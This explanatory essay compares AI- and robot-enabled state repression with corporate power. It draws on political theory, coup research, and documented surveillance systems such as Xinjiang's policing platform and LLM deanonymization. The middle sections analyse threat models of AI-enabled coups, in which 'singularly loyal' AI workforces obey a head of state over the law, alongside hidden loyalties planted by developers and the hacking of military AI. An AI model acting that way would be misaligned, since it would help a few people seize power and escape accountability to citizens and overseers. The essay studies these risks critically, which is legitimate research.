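# State repression with AI and robots compared with corporate power over populations

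## What do repression, corporate power and the monopoly on violence mean?

State repression is a government's use or threat of sanctions to stop people from opposing it. Corporate power is a company's ability to shape what people can do, know or earn, whether or not the company can use force. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots matter to both because watching, sorting and physically controlling large numbers of people has always taken a lot of human labour, and machines can now do part of it. Private companies build most of these machines, so governments usually have to buy or rent them from firms that already hold some power over the public.

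As of late 2026, AI models can read text, follow speech and interpret images in quantities no human staff could handle. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an organisation can run many at once. Examining every message sent in a city, or every hour of every employee's working day, therefore takes far fewer people than it once did.

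### Repression and its three steps

Political scientists mostly follow a definition that *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) takes from Robert Goldstein. A government represses when it uses or threatens physical sanctions against a person or organisation inside its own territory, in order to punish the target and deter activities or beliefs that it sees as a challenge to its personnel, practices or institutions. A government that jails one blogger, for example, is also warning others who might write the same thing.

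Coercion is a wider term that means making someone act, or refrain from acting, by force or a credible threat of harm. Police who deter burglary with the prospect of prison are coercing people, but Davenport does not count that as repression. He reserves the word for uses of state power that violate personal safety, fair treatment by police and courts, or freedoms such as speech and assembly. Repression can be legal under the government's own laws, target opponents who pose no real danger, or fail. It can be secret or open, and it includes violence by government-sponsored militias. Davenport also lists spying, which does not quite fit the words "physical sanctions", since an official who opens a letter has not touched the person who wrote it. Spying fits better if one treats surveillance as a step towards a sanction.

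Earl, Maher and Pan define repression more broadly in *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, as anything that raises the costs of activism or protest, whether intentionally or not. Under this definition, companies can repress people too. The definition is useful, but it makes states and companies harder to compare because it uses the same word for a firm sacking a campaigner and a government jailing one. Davenport's narrower usage distinguishes between the two.

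Repression can be split into three steps: knowing, deterring and forcing. Knowing is surveillance, which means finding out who opposes the government, what they plan and whom they talk to. Deterring is using threats to make people expect a penalty, so that most of them never act. Forcing is arresting, injuring or killing people. A government can take one of these steps without the others. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, police in Moscow were reportedly stopping people in the street and making them show their phone messages. In Scientific American's *Russia Is Using 'Digital Repression' to Suppress Dissent*, the sociologist Jennifer Earl doubted that the police were after information, which the state could get far more efficiently by monitoring internet traffic. She thought the checks were more of a performance meant to scare people, which would make them deterrence with very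 little knowing. A hidden wiretap, by contrast, tells police a good deal but frightens nobody until an arrest or a leak reveals it.

The distinction between monitoring people and using force against them matters for AI, since a system that helps with the first may not help with the second, which still requires a person or machine to be physically present. According to Davenport, later researchers have pictured leaders as weighing the benefits of repression against its costs, its alternatives and its chance of success. Cheaper surveillance lowers one of the costs, but its effect on the chance of success is harder to predict. Earl, who had reviewed 192 studies of digital repression with her co-authors, told Scientific American that such efforts backfire "plenty of times" and increase protest.

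### Weber's definition of the state

Companies also spy on people and threaten them, so these acts alone don't distinguish a government from a company. The usual distinction comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that a state can be defined only by the means peculiar to it, physical force, and not by its goals. He defined a state as a community which, inside a particular territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force".

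Weber glosses "legitimate" as "considered to be legitimate", so he is describing what people believe about the force, not praising it. A brutal government can meet the definition as long as enough people accept that it has the right to use force.

The word "claims" in Weber's definition matters just as much. The state claims the right to use force and to decide who else may use it. In Weber's account, other institutions and individuals have that right "only to the extent to which the state permits it". The monopoly is therefore compatible with armed bank guards, licensed hunters, householders who fight off intruders, and a private arms industry. Barrett-Taylor and Ford point out in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"* that states have always relied on private firms to equip their forces, from shipbuilders onwards. Ordinary crime does not refute the claim either, provided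 the state can usually enforce it, which is why the definition includes the word "successfully". A government does not have a monopoly if a rebel militia runs half the country, even if it claims one.

Weber added that lasting rule requires both an obedient staff and control of the material goods needed for violence. Pay and honour keep the staff loyal. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, an encyclopedia article, argues that if a monopoly on violence defines the state, then every government has agents who could carry out repression and some equipment and skill to do it.

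### How states won the monopoly

The monopoly is fairly recent. Weber noted in the same lecture that kin groups and many other institutions once treated physical force as normal. The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how that ended in Europe in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), which compared early rulers to racketeers. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges for protection from it. Tilly argued that a government does much the same when it stirs up a war and taxes its subjects to fight it.

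Early rulers had armed competitors at home. Lords kept private troops, and a king needed some of those troops to fight a war, although the same lords might later join his enemies. In England, the Tudor monarchs broke up the great lords' bands of retainers, razed their fortresses, curbed their use of violence to settle disputes, and discouraged tenants from following them. In France, Louis XIII, advised by Cardinal Richelieu, began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the end of that decade, but Tilly estimates that the doctrine took another half-century to become effective.

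After disarming the lords, kings could not afford enough officials to reach every subject, so they ruled through local landowners, who had wide discretion in their districts and might side with a rebellion. Governments eventually reduced this reliance by placing their own officials in local communities and encouraging police forces that answered to the government rather than to local patrons. According to the historian Lawrence Stone, whom Tilly quotes, the growth of a police force made the state's monopoly on violence effective in England's smallest villages only in the nineteenth century.

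Private wealth was part of the process from early on. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522 to fight the emperor Charles V, and later rulers relied heavily on bankers for credit. Tilly argues that rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal where ordinary people vigorously resisted war taxes and conscription.

Tilly acknowledged that the essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". It concerns Western Europe and would need much more support as a general law. Still, it makes it hard to think of the monopoly on violence as something states simply have. Rulers took it from armed rivals over several generations, using other people's money, and they continued to need other people's cooperation.

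### Corporate power

Much research on business power concerns what companies can do to governments. In *Business power in contemporary democracies*, Culpepper (2025) argues that organised business is losing political power while large corporations, acting individually, have become central to politics everywhere. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) define power between states and AI firms as each side's ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They stress that each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it.

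A common scheme divides power by how visible it is. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies it to AI. Instrumental power is direct and observable, as when a company lobbies a legislator or closely controls its employees. Structural power comes from position, as when a firm that owns most of the computing capacity in a market can set terms without having to ask for them. Discursive power shapes what people want and regard as normal. The paper's example is Amazon's Ring video doorbell, which may make it seem ordinary to watch one's own street constantly. The paper applies the same scheme to governments, so the scheme distinguishes between methods of power but not between states and companies.

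It is useful to distinguish force from other means of control. A government can control people by locking them up. A company mostly controls them through access, information and dependence, although the East India Company also kept a private army. A company decides who may use its service and on what terms. It holds records about people and chooses much of what they see. It may also be the only realistic source of something they need, so that leaving would be worse than accepting its terms.

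The distinction between state and corporate power is blurred, because companies often rely on the state's force. An employer doesn't need guards to dismiss someone, but if that person refuses to leave the building, the employer will call the police. Property and contract law let companies draw on public force as a last resort, and a legislature that changes those laws changes what companies can do.

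### Domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an ancient Roman idea of domination that applies to both states and companies. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as the power to interfere with a person's choice at will, or more or less at will, whether or not any interference occurs. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

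Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. Pettit denies that this is freedom, because the worker speaks only by permission. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he explains that the Romans made the same point with a slave who has a kindly and gullible master. The slave does almost as he likes all day, but he still has a master. By Pettit's rough test, people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

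(Weber's translators use "domination" too, for any rule that people obey. Pettit's sense is different, since a government that its citizens properly control would not dominate them.)

The Roman tradition had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and domination by private parties (*dominium*), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Philosophers who follow Pettit hold that domination remains if the powerful merely restrain themselves, and that only an outside check reduces it. On this view, a police chief's assurance that cameras will never follow protesters and a company's pledge not to read private messages are worth little until somebody else can enforce them.

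Critics reply that the idea is too broad. Any strong man could overpower his weaker neighbours, and any carer could hurt a patient, yet it seems odd to say that gentle people dominate others just by being strong. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. That would exclude gentle people, but it would also exclude a government that keeps a file on every citizen and has not yet opened one. Pettit's own answer seems better. He applies the idea only to choices that matter for a decent life, such as speech, association, work and where to live, and asks for adequate security in those choices, with social norms providing some of the protection.

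The political theorist Ian Shapiro raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that domination shows who is exposed to power but is a poor guide to who will be hurt. In the 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over left-wing and right-wing Americans, but only people on the left had much reason to fear him.

### Three cases

Some invented cases show how the terms apply, and where they strain.

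Suppose a city's police hire a contractor to run facial recognition cameras on the streets. The police decide whom to look for and whom to arrest. If they are looking for car thieves, the surveillance is ordinary law enforcement. If they want a list of everyone who attended an opposition rally in order to punish them, the surveillance is the knowing step of repression, and the repression is the government's even though a private company's employees do the watching. The contractor acts with permission and arrests nobody, so Weber's monopoly is intact, but the contractor still has corporate power through the information it holds. Srivastava and Bullock name the data-analysis company Palantir and the spyware maker NSO Group as real examples of businesses in which predictive policing and spyware serve commercial and governmental purposes together.

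An employer who records every keystroke is not engaged in repression in Davenport's sense, because no government is involved and nobody faces violence. The employer's power comes from information about the staff and their dependence on the job. It can also be coercive, because losing a wage is a harm and the employer may be able to threaten it credibly. The degree of domination depends on what the employer can do with the records. A manager who can fire at will, in a town with no other jobs, dominates the staff even without ever looking at the records. There is much less domination if the law requires a good reason and a fair procedure for firing, and similar work is easy to find.

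Software complicates this a little. In some warehouses, algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of people who fall behind, and workers typically have no way to contest the result. Some theorists conclude that a system can dominate people by itself, but Pettit insists that domination always involves an agent, which here would presumably be the company that put the software in charge. If the police demand the employer's keystroke logs to find out who wrote a leaflet, those logs start to serve the government's repression.

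In the last example, a firm has control by access because it runs a communications service that it can switch off for any region or customer. Even if the service is never interrupted, its users can talk to one another through it only as long as the firm allows it. This is domination in Pettit's sense unless a court or regulator can stop the firm from cutting them off. If a government orders the firm to cut the service the day before a demonstration and threatens to punish anyone who gets around the block, the government is using the firm to carry out repression.

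A firm that supplies an army with software fires no weapon and claims no right to. Barrett-Taylor and Ford nonetheless argue that armed forces which rent software and cloud computing can operate only as long as the provider is willing and able to maintain access, and that this makes the state's claim to a monopoly on violence conditional. They illustrate the danger with accidental outages and expired verification keys on commercial platforms, but a supplier's deliberate refusal would be a stronger example. The dependence is real, but whether it weakens the monopoly depends on what "successfully" means in Weber's definition. If the definition concerns only the right to use force, a supplier's ability to cut off access doesn't affect the monopoly. If a successful claim also requires that the state can act when its supplier objects, that ability matters a great deal, and some people go on to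 argue that a state must control private AI to remain a state.

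## Why do rulers depend on other people, and could machines end that dependence?

No ruler can watch, arrest and guard a whole population alone. Other people have to read the informers' reports, drive the vans, lock the cells and, at worst, fire into a crowd, and any of them may refuse. Weber noted that lasting rule needs an obedient staff. The staff usually know this, which gives them leverage over the ruler. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Svolik (2012) quotes David Hume's remark that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his own armed guards "like men, by their opinion".

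### Refusal, bargaining and coups

Most repression never involves the army. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) argues that authoritarian leaders keep power mainly by stopping opponents from organising, and that specialised security agencies routinely do this work. If prevention fails and tens of thousands of people take to the streets, the police and the secret service lack the staff, equipment and training to respond, and the ruler has to call in the army.

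When a ruler needs the army to put down an uprising, its commanders can obey, stand aside, demand concessions or take power themselves. Svolik describes this as a problem of moral hazard, because the weapons and privileges that enable soldiers to crush the opposition also enable them to turn on the ruler. Keeping the army weak reduces that danger but leaves the ruler more vulnerable to the public.

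Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, deliberately kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics. When some soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed his defence minister. The policy held for decades, until the uprising that began in 2010 overwhelmed the police. When Ben Ali ordered the army to help them, its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused, and in January 2011 Ben Ali fled the country.

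In Egypt, by contrast, the army had been the regime's main support since 1952 and ran many businesses, which Svolik compares to the bonuses Roman emperors paid their guards. It too refused to put down the 2011 uprising, apparently calculating that it could keep its privileges under the next government.

Besides refusing orders or staging coups, armies often bargain with rulers. In 1936 the Cuban president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a bigger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and it did. At the height of his popularity in 1998, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out one army chief, but when he tried to dismiss the next one a year later, the army deposed him. Svolik calls this kind of bargaining brinkmanship, because each side deliberately runs a risk of military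 intervention that both would rather avoid.

Dictators forced from office between 1946 and 2008 were removed far more often by people they relied on than by the public. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means in that period. In the 303 cases where the manner of their fall is clear, regime insiders removed 205 leaders (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign powers account for the other 36. Insiders include members of the inner circle and the government as well as the security forces, so this isn't a count of mutinies. The list also leaves out dictators who died naturally or retired by the rules, so it shows how dictators fall but not how likely they are to fall.

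Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed in *The Logic of Political Survival*, describes the same dependence more generally. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can buy the support of a small coalition with private rewards such as contracts, posts and cash. A large coalition has too many members to bribe, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads and working courts.

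Members stay loyal while they expect more from the current ruler than from a challenger, and one reason to stay is that a challenger might drop them. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) adds that members may be just as unsure of keeping their places under the current ruler, which affects how willing they are to back a coup. The theory is mostly about the number of supporters and less about which of them are armed, although that is what matters during an uprising.

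### What happens when forces defect

Romania in December 1989 is a clear case of a ruler's dependence on other people. Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timișoara, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. According to Svolik's book, protests then spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

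One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead the 38th Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and enough other officers obeyed that the 38th Army went in with other units. The troops killed at least several hundred people, and Xu went to prison.

The best-known statistics on the subject come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had major goals, such as toppling a government or freeing a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Among campaigns that met government repression, nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed than violent ones. Erica Chenoweth, who had studied terrorism and civil war, had previously suspected that only violent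 force brought about major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019).

Stephan and Chenoweth explain the gap partly by defection, in which members of the security forces or officials refuse to carry out orders. An unarmed crowd doesn't give the government the excuse to shoot that an armed rebellion does, and it is more likely to win over soldiers and former supporters of the regime.

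We cannot tell from the numbers how much defection contributes to a ruler's fall. People may choose peaceful methods where the government already looks shaky, which would make those methods seem more effective than they are. Soldiers may also abandon a ruler because they can see that he is losing, in which case their defection is partly a result of his weakness. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a formal model of how officials decide whether to repress, allows for something like this, because an official's choice depends partly on what he expects other officials to do. If officials do decide this way, obedience can last for years and then collapse within hours.

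Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Only about 8% of violent campaigns succeeded in the later period, so the decline doesn't show that violence works better. Chenoweth attributed much of the decline to the movements themselves, including smaller turnouts and too much reliance on street demonstrations. Governments had also learned from earlier uprisings. Nearly all of the decline happened before today's AI existed, so AI can't be the main cause.

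### How AI could remove the limit

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments and economies bit by bit, without any sudden takeover, as those institutions stop needing them. Part of the argument concerns the security apparatus, meaning the police, the intelligence services and the military.

On their account, a human security apparatus ties a government to its people in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to its own forces, or to the part of the population from which it recruits them, because the forces could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. The forces can also use their discretion to refuse orders, either as a whole organisation or as individual officers. Automation weakens both ties, since robots have no relatives in the crowd and no careers to protect under the next government. Kulveit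 and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state break up unrest before it grew large enough to matter, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

The paper predicts that states will want such AI systems even without any plan for tyranny, because the systems do not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. These advantages depend heavily on someone having managed to control the systems. The paper also argues that governments living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and that a government that taxed AI profits might become less responsive too. In Tilly's account, European rulers conceded rights where their subjects resisted taxes and conscription. A ruler who needed neither taxes nor conscripts would have less reason to make concessions.

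Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that a leader who can cheaply frighten the members of his winning coalition no longer has to pay them. He also doesn't have to pay wages to an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about people who do not yet hold absolute power. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, worries that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize control even of an established democracy. A coup has so far required persuading soldiers to take part. Forethought argues that this would change if a state replaced much of its human staff with an AI workforce that was "singularly loyal", meaning that it obeyed one person or a small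 group above everything else. (It treats secret loyalties, which a developer might hide in such systems, as a separate danger.)

One of its scenarios shows how this could happen without much of a conspiracy. As tension with a rival power rises, military officials buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey an illegal order, including one that helps him stay in power.

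After a coup, Forethought notes, a junta normally still needs the officers who put it in power, and they can remove it later. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could keep a copy of a loyal model and go on replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty would not fade with age or between generations, as it does among people.

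All of this assumes machines far more capable than those that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. AI agents have since become much better at office work, but physical machines lag behind, so a ruler could automate the repressive work of analysts and clerks sooner than that of riot police.

### How much would a ruler have to automate?

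An invented example shows why rulers could stop depending on other people before machines have replaced every soldier.

Suppose a ruler has 100 security units of equal strength and needs 60 of them to put down an uprising. Each human unit obeys with probability one half, so he can expect 50 to obey, which is 10 too few. If he replaces 20 of the units with machines that always obey, he can expect 40 of the remaining 80 human units to obey, which brings the total to 60. He needs 20 machines to make up a shortfall of 10 because he could already expect half of the units they replace to obey.

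In general, let f be the share of units that must obey, q the probability that a human unit obeys, and a the share of units that are machines. The share that obeys is then a + (1 − a)q. Setting this equal to f and solving for a gives the share that the ruler has to automate:

a = (f − q) / (1 − q)

With f = 0.6 and q = 0.5, machines must make up 20% of the ruler's forces. That share rises to about 43% if q is 0.3, and to 60%, the full requirement, if no human unit will obey. If q is 0.6 or more, he needs no machines.

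The size of f depends on the job. Holding down a whole country takes a large force, but seizing a capital may not. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If five units in a hundred were enough, automating 5% would suffice even if every human soldier refused to take part. But the plotters would still need the other 95 units to stay in their barracks, and the people in those units would decide whether to do so.

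The formula treats q as fixed, but q can change. If refusal spreads from unit to unit and q drops from one half to zero on the day, a ruler who automated 20% has 20 dependable units when he needs 60. A cautious ruler would therefore automate more. But the machines may also raise q. Soldiers who expect the regime to survive have more reason to stay loyal, and a visible block of units that will certainly obey makes survival look more likely.

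A ruler can also raise q directly. A reader who replied to Roff's article suggested that riot-control robots might still need human operators, but that there could be fewer of them, working unarmed in a handful of buildings under close digital supervision. A few armed loyalists could then watch many operators. In the example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect as replacing 20 units. AI that reads every officer's messages for signs of disloyalty might raise q that much without any robots.

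### Would rulers choose repression?

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a formal model of a state's motive for repression. In the model, the state acts for the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt. Firms can use either labour or machines to perform each task in the economy. As they automate more tasks, a larger share of income goes to the owners, and revolt becomes more attractive to workers.

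In the model, a worker who stays at home keeps the wage w. One who joins a revolt gives up the wage, bears a cost c and gains a benefit b if the revolt succeeds, where b grows with the returns to capital. Joining is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds (w + c)/b. As an invented example, if the wage is 4, the cost 1 and the benefit 10, a worker joins when the chance is better than 50%. If automation cuts the wage to 2 and raises the benefit to 12, the worker joins when the chance is better than 25%. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but each has only a rough private idea of how strong the regime is and has to guess what the others will do.

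In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the state can hold back automation, share some of the gains through taxes and public goods, or use repression. Sharing costs more as automation advances because workers need more compensation, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. Past some point, repression is therefore cheaper, and using it allows still more automation. In the long run, the economy ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the growth of capital eventually gives its owners a reason to back a coup.

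The result depends heavily on the assumption about costs, and both outcomes have occurred. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the American authorities compensated miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

The model also leaves out the problem this section began with, because it automates workers but not soldiers. Repression has a fixed cost in the model because, according to a footnote, it requires security forces "trained and willing" to suppress protest. The model assumes they are willing once the state has paid. The state in the model is more inclined to choose repression when it is cheaper, so machines that replaced soldiers would add to the effect of machines that replaced workers.

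Other recent work gives security technology a smaller or more conditional role. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) concludes that the greatest threat to democracies is the automation of ordinary work and the inequality it may bring, with automated militaries and cheaper repression contributing. Gomes (2026) models a government that keeps control by investing in digital surveillance. In the model, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with fast progress in AI if the surveillance works well, but if it works badly, harsher rule goes with declining AI technology and lower output. These are all models or forecasts, and none measures what a government with automated forces has done.

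### Would the machines be more dependable?

The most obvious difficulty for the whole argument is that human forces often do obey. In 2011 the Libyan and Syrian militaries initially stayed loyal and fought, and Iranian forces killed protesters in January 2026. Rulers have long known how to make obedience more likely. Syria's Asad family favoured fellow Alawis, a minority sect, for key security posts, and Svolik notes that such officers may fear that their whole community will fall with the regime. Other rulers rely on foreign troops, as in Bahrain, where 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia rescued the monarchy.

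In the terms of the example, q was already above f in these countries, so machines would have changed little during the uprisings. They would matter more in countries like Tunisia, where the army stood aside. Machines might also have effects that no list of uprisings records. A ruler might use them to carry out extreme orders that he would never give to soldiers, because he expects them to refuse. And even an obedient army demands something in return, as Egypt's did, but a ruler with machines could give it less.

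In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues, contrary to Forethought, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. His first reason is that hackers and hostile AI agents can reach such states from across any border. His second is that authoritarian rule works largely by threat, which is useless against an AI agent. The police can frighten, try and imprison a disloyal officer, but not software. They can't appeal to its patriotism either, since he considers "machine loyalty" only a simulation of loyalty. He adds that AI will leave these governments with many citizens who resent losing their jobs.

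The point about simulated loyalty seems weak, because a ruler only needs his drones to obey him, and plenty of human guards have served for the pay. But Veitch is right that a ruler can use punishment to regain control of people but not of machines. He can threaten a wavering general's family, but when an autonomous system behaves in a way nobody predicted, he has to quickly find engineers who can correct it. Veitch argues from legal theory and offers no case of a regime that AI has weakened, so his forecast is as untested as the one he opposes.

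Hacking is a stronger objection, and Forethought accepts it. It says an attacker with a large lead in hacking ability could disable some military systems and seize others at the same time. Such simultaneous failures are more dangerous than separate ones. Suppose the 20 machine units in the example work 90% of the time. If they fail separately, the ruler loses about two on a typical day, but if they all run the same software and fail together, he loses all 20 on one day in ten and is left with the 40 human units that obey. He might accept that risk, but a ruler who had automated everything would have no force on that day, and might face his own machines under the attacker's control.

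Whether machines always obey also depends on how they are designed. Developers could build military AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought would like autonomous systems to do so even when a commander insists that an order is lawful, but it doubts that armed forces will trust a machine to judge. Current military systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to the human operator. A state that built in such refusals would give its machines something like General Ammar's discretion. To get around them, the ruler would have to change the software before a crisis, and other people might notice.

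A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on other people. Machines need engineers, spare parts, chips, software updates and electricity, and Svolik's moral hazard applies to anyone who controls these things. A technician who can switch off a thousand drones has more leverage than a sergeant. But there are far fewer technicians than soldiers, so a ruler can watch them more closely and pay them better. Technicians also work far from the crowd and aren't asked to shoot anyone, so they may feel less need to refuse.

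When Romania's soldiers stopped using force, the government fell within days. Engineers and suppliers could wear down an automated regime over months or years, but they would find it hard to bring it down that quickly. If a maintenance crew walks out, machines that are charged and in good repair can keep working, perhaps for weeks, which may be longer than an uprising lasts. If a foreign chip maker cut off supplies or a software company withheld updates, the effect would take longer still, unless the company could switch the machines off remotely.

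## How does AI surveillance pick out opponents, and where does it err?

A ruler with dependable forces, whether soldiers or machines, still has to tell them whom to arrest. To identify opponents, someone has to listen to calls, read messages and compare files. AI can now do much of this work, but it doesn't always pick the right people.

### From data to arrest

Most surveillance systems work in five steps. Operators collect data, match each item to a person, link each person's items into one record, sort people by how suspicious they look, and act on the result. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that this kind of surveillance feeds predictive policing, which lets a government repress people for what they might do.

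The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked official bulletins about it in 2019. The platform collected data from checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, devices that log nearby phones, and spyware that police made some Uyghurs install. Officers used a mobile app to add details such as people's blood type and electricity use.

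*China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) is Human Rights Watch's analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees. One case shows how the process works. The platform flagged a woman, called Ms T in the report, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. By then the authorities had sent Ms T to a camp.

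In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious". Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706, so about two-thirds were detained almost immediately. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet deal with 5,508. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but specialists who examined them for ICIJ judged them authentic.

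More recent plans follow the same steps. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) that it had banned a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built it.

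### What language models change

For a long time, governments could collect far more data than they could read. After Edward Snowden revealed mass data collection by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, Congress asked the agency to justify spending billions of dollars. The agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group, according to *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026). Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden story, argues that language models can analyse what the agencies collect, including data bought from companies, so the extent of surveillance now depends on "policy and budget priorities alone".

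The 2025 +972 Magazine investigation *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, uses small language models to transcribe intercepted Arabic calls and translate them into Hebrew. Commanders in the occupied West Bank can now choose suspects without knowing Arabic or waiting for a linguist. The models also pick out people who express anger at the occupation. The unit was training a much larger model on about 100 billion words of Arabic to answer questions about particular people, but the reporters could not tell whether it was in use.

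Small languages once gave their speakers some protection, because few analysts knew them and companies had little reason to build software for them. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean.

Language models can also work out who is behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so a government could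 try a million accounts for a few million dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their own names are easier to find than people who are hiding, so a careful dissident would probably be harder to identify than these users were.

People still do some of the monitoring and censorship. China's "public opinion monitoring" industry employed tens of thousands of people before AI took over some of their tasks, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need human reviewers for cultural and political judgement, though they expect that need to shrink. Offline, the Chinese Communist Party relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet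 nor democracy’s death sentence* stresses.

The performance of the newest systems is mostly secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) had to infer from leaks, procurement notices and policy documents that intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and choose targets.

### Rare opponents and false alarms

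The main argument that such systems must fail comes from Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Any system that scores people needs a threshold above which it flags someone. If the government lowers the threshold, it catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people (false positives), and raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better software cannot remove this trade-off, and that governments will repeatedly lower the threshold before sensitive dates and raise it after a backlash.

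The trade-off is especially bad when opponents are rare. Suppose a government scans 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are opponents, using a test with 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of opponents) and 99% specificity (it clears 99% of everyone else). The test flags 99 opponents, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people flagged, or about 1%, are opponents.

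In general, if b is the base rate (the share of the population who are threats), s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

share of flags that are right = bs / [bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

Raising the threshold increases this share, but the system misses more threats. If a stricter setting cut false positives a hundredfold but missed half the threats, the system would flag 50 threats and about 100 harmless people, so about a third of the flags would be right.

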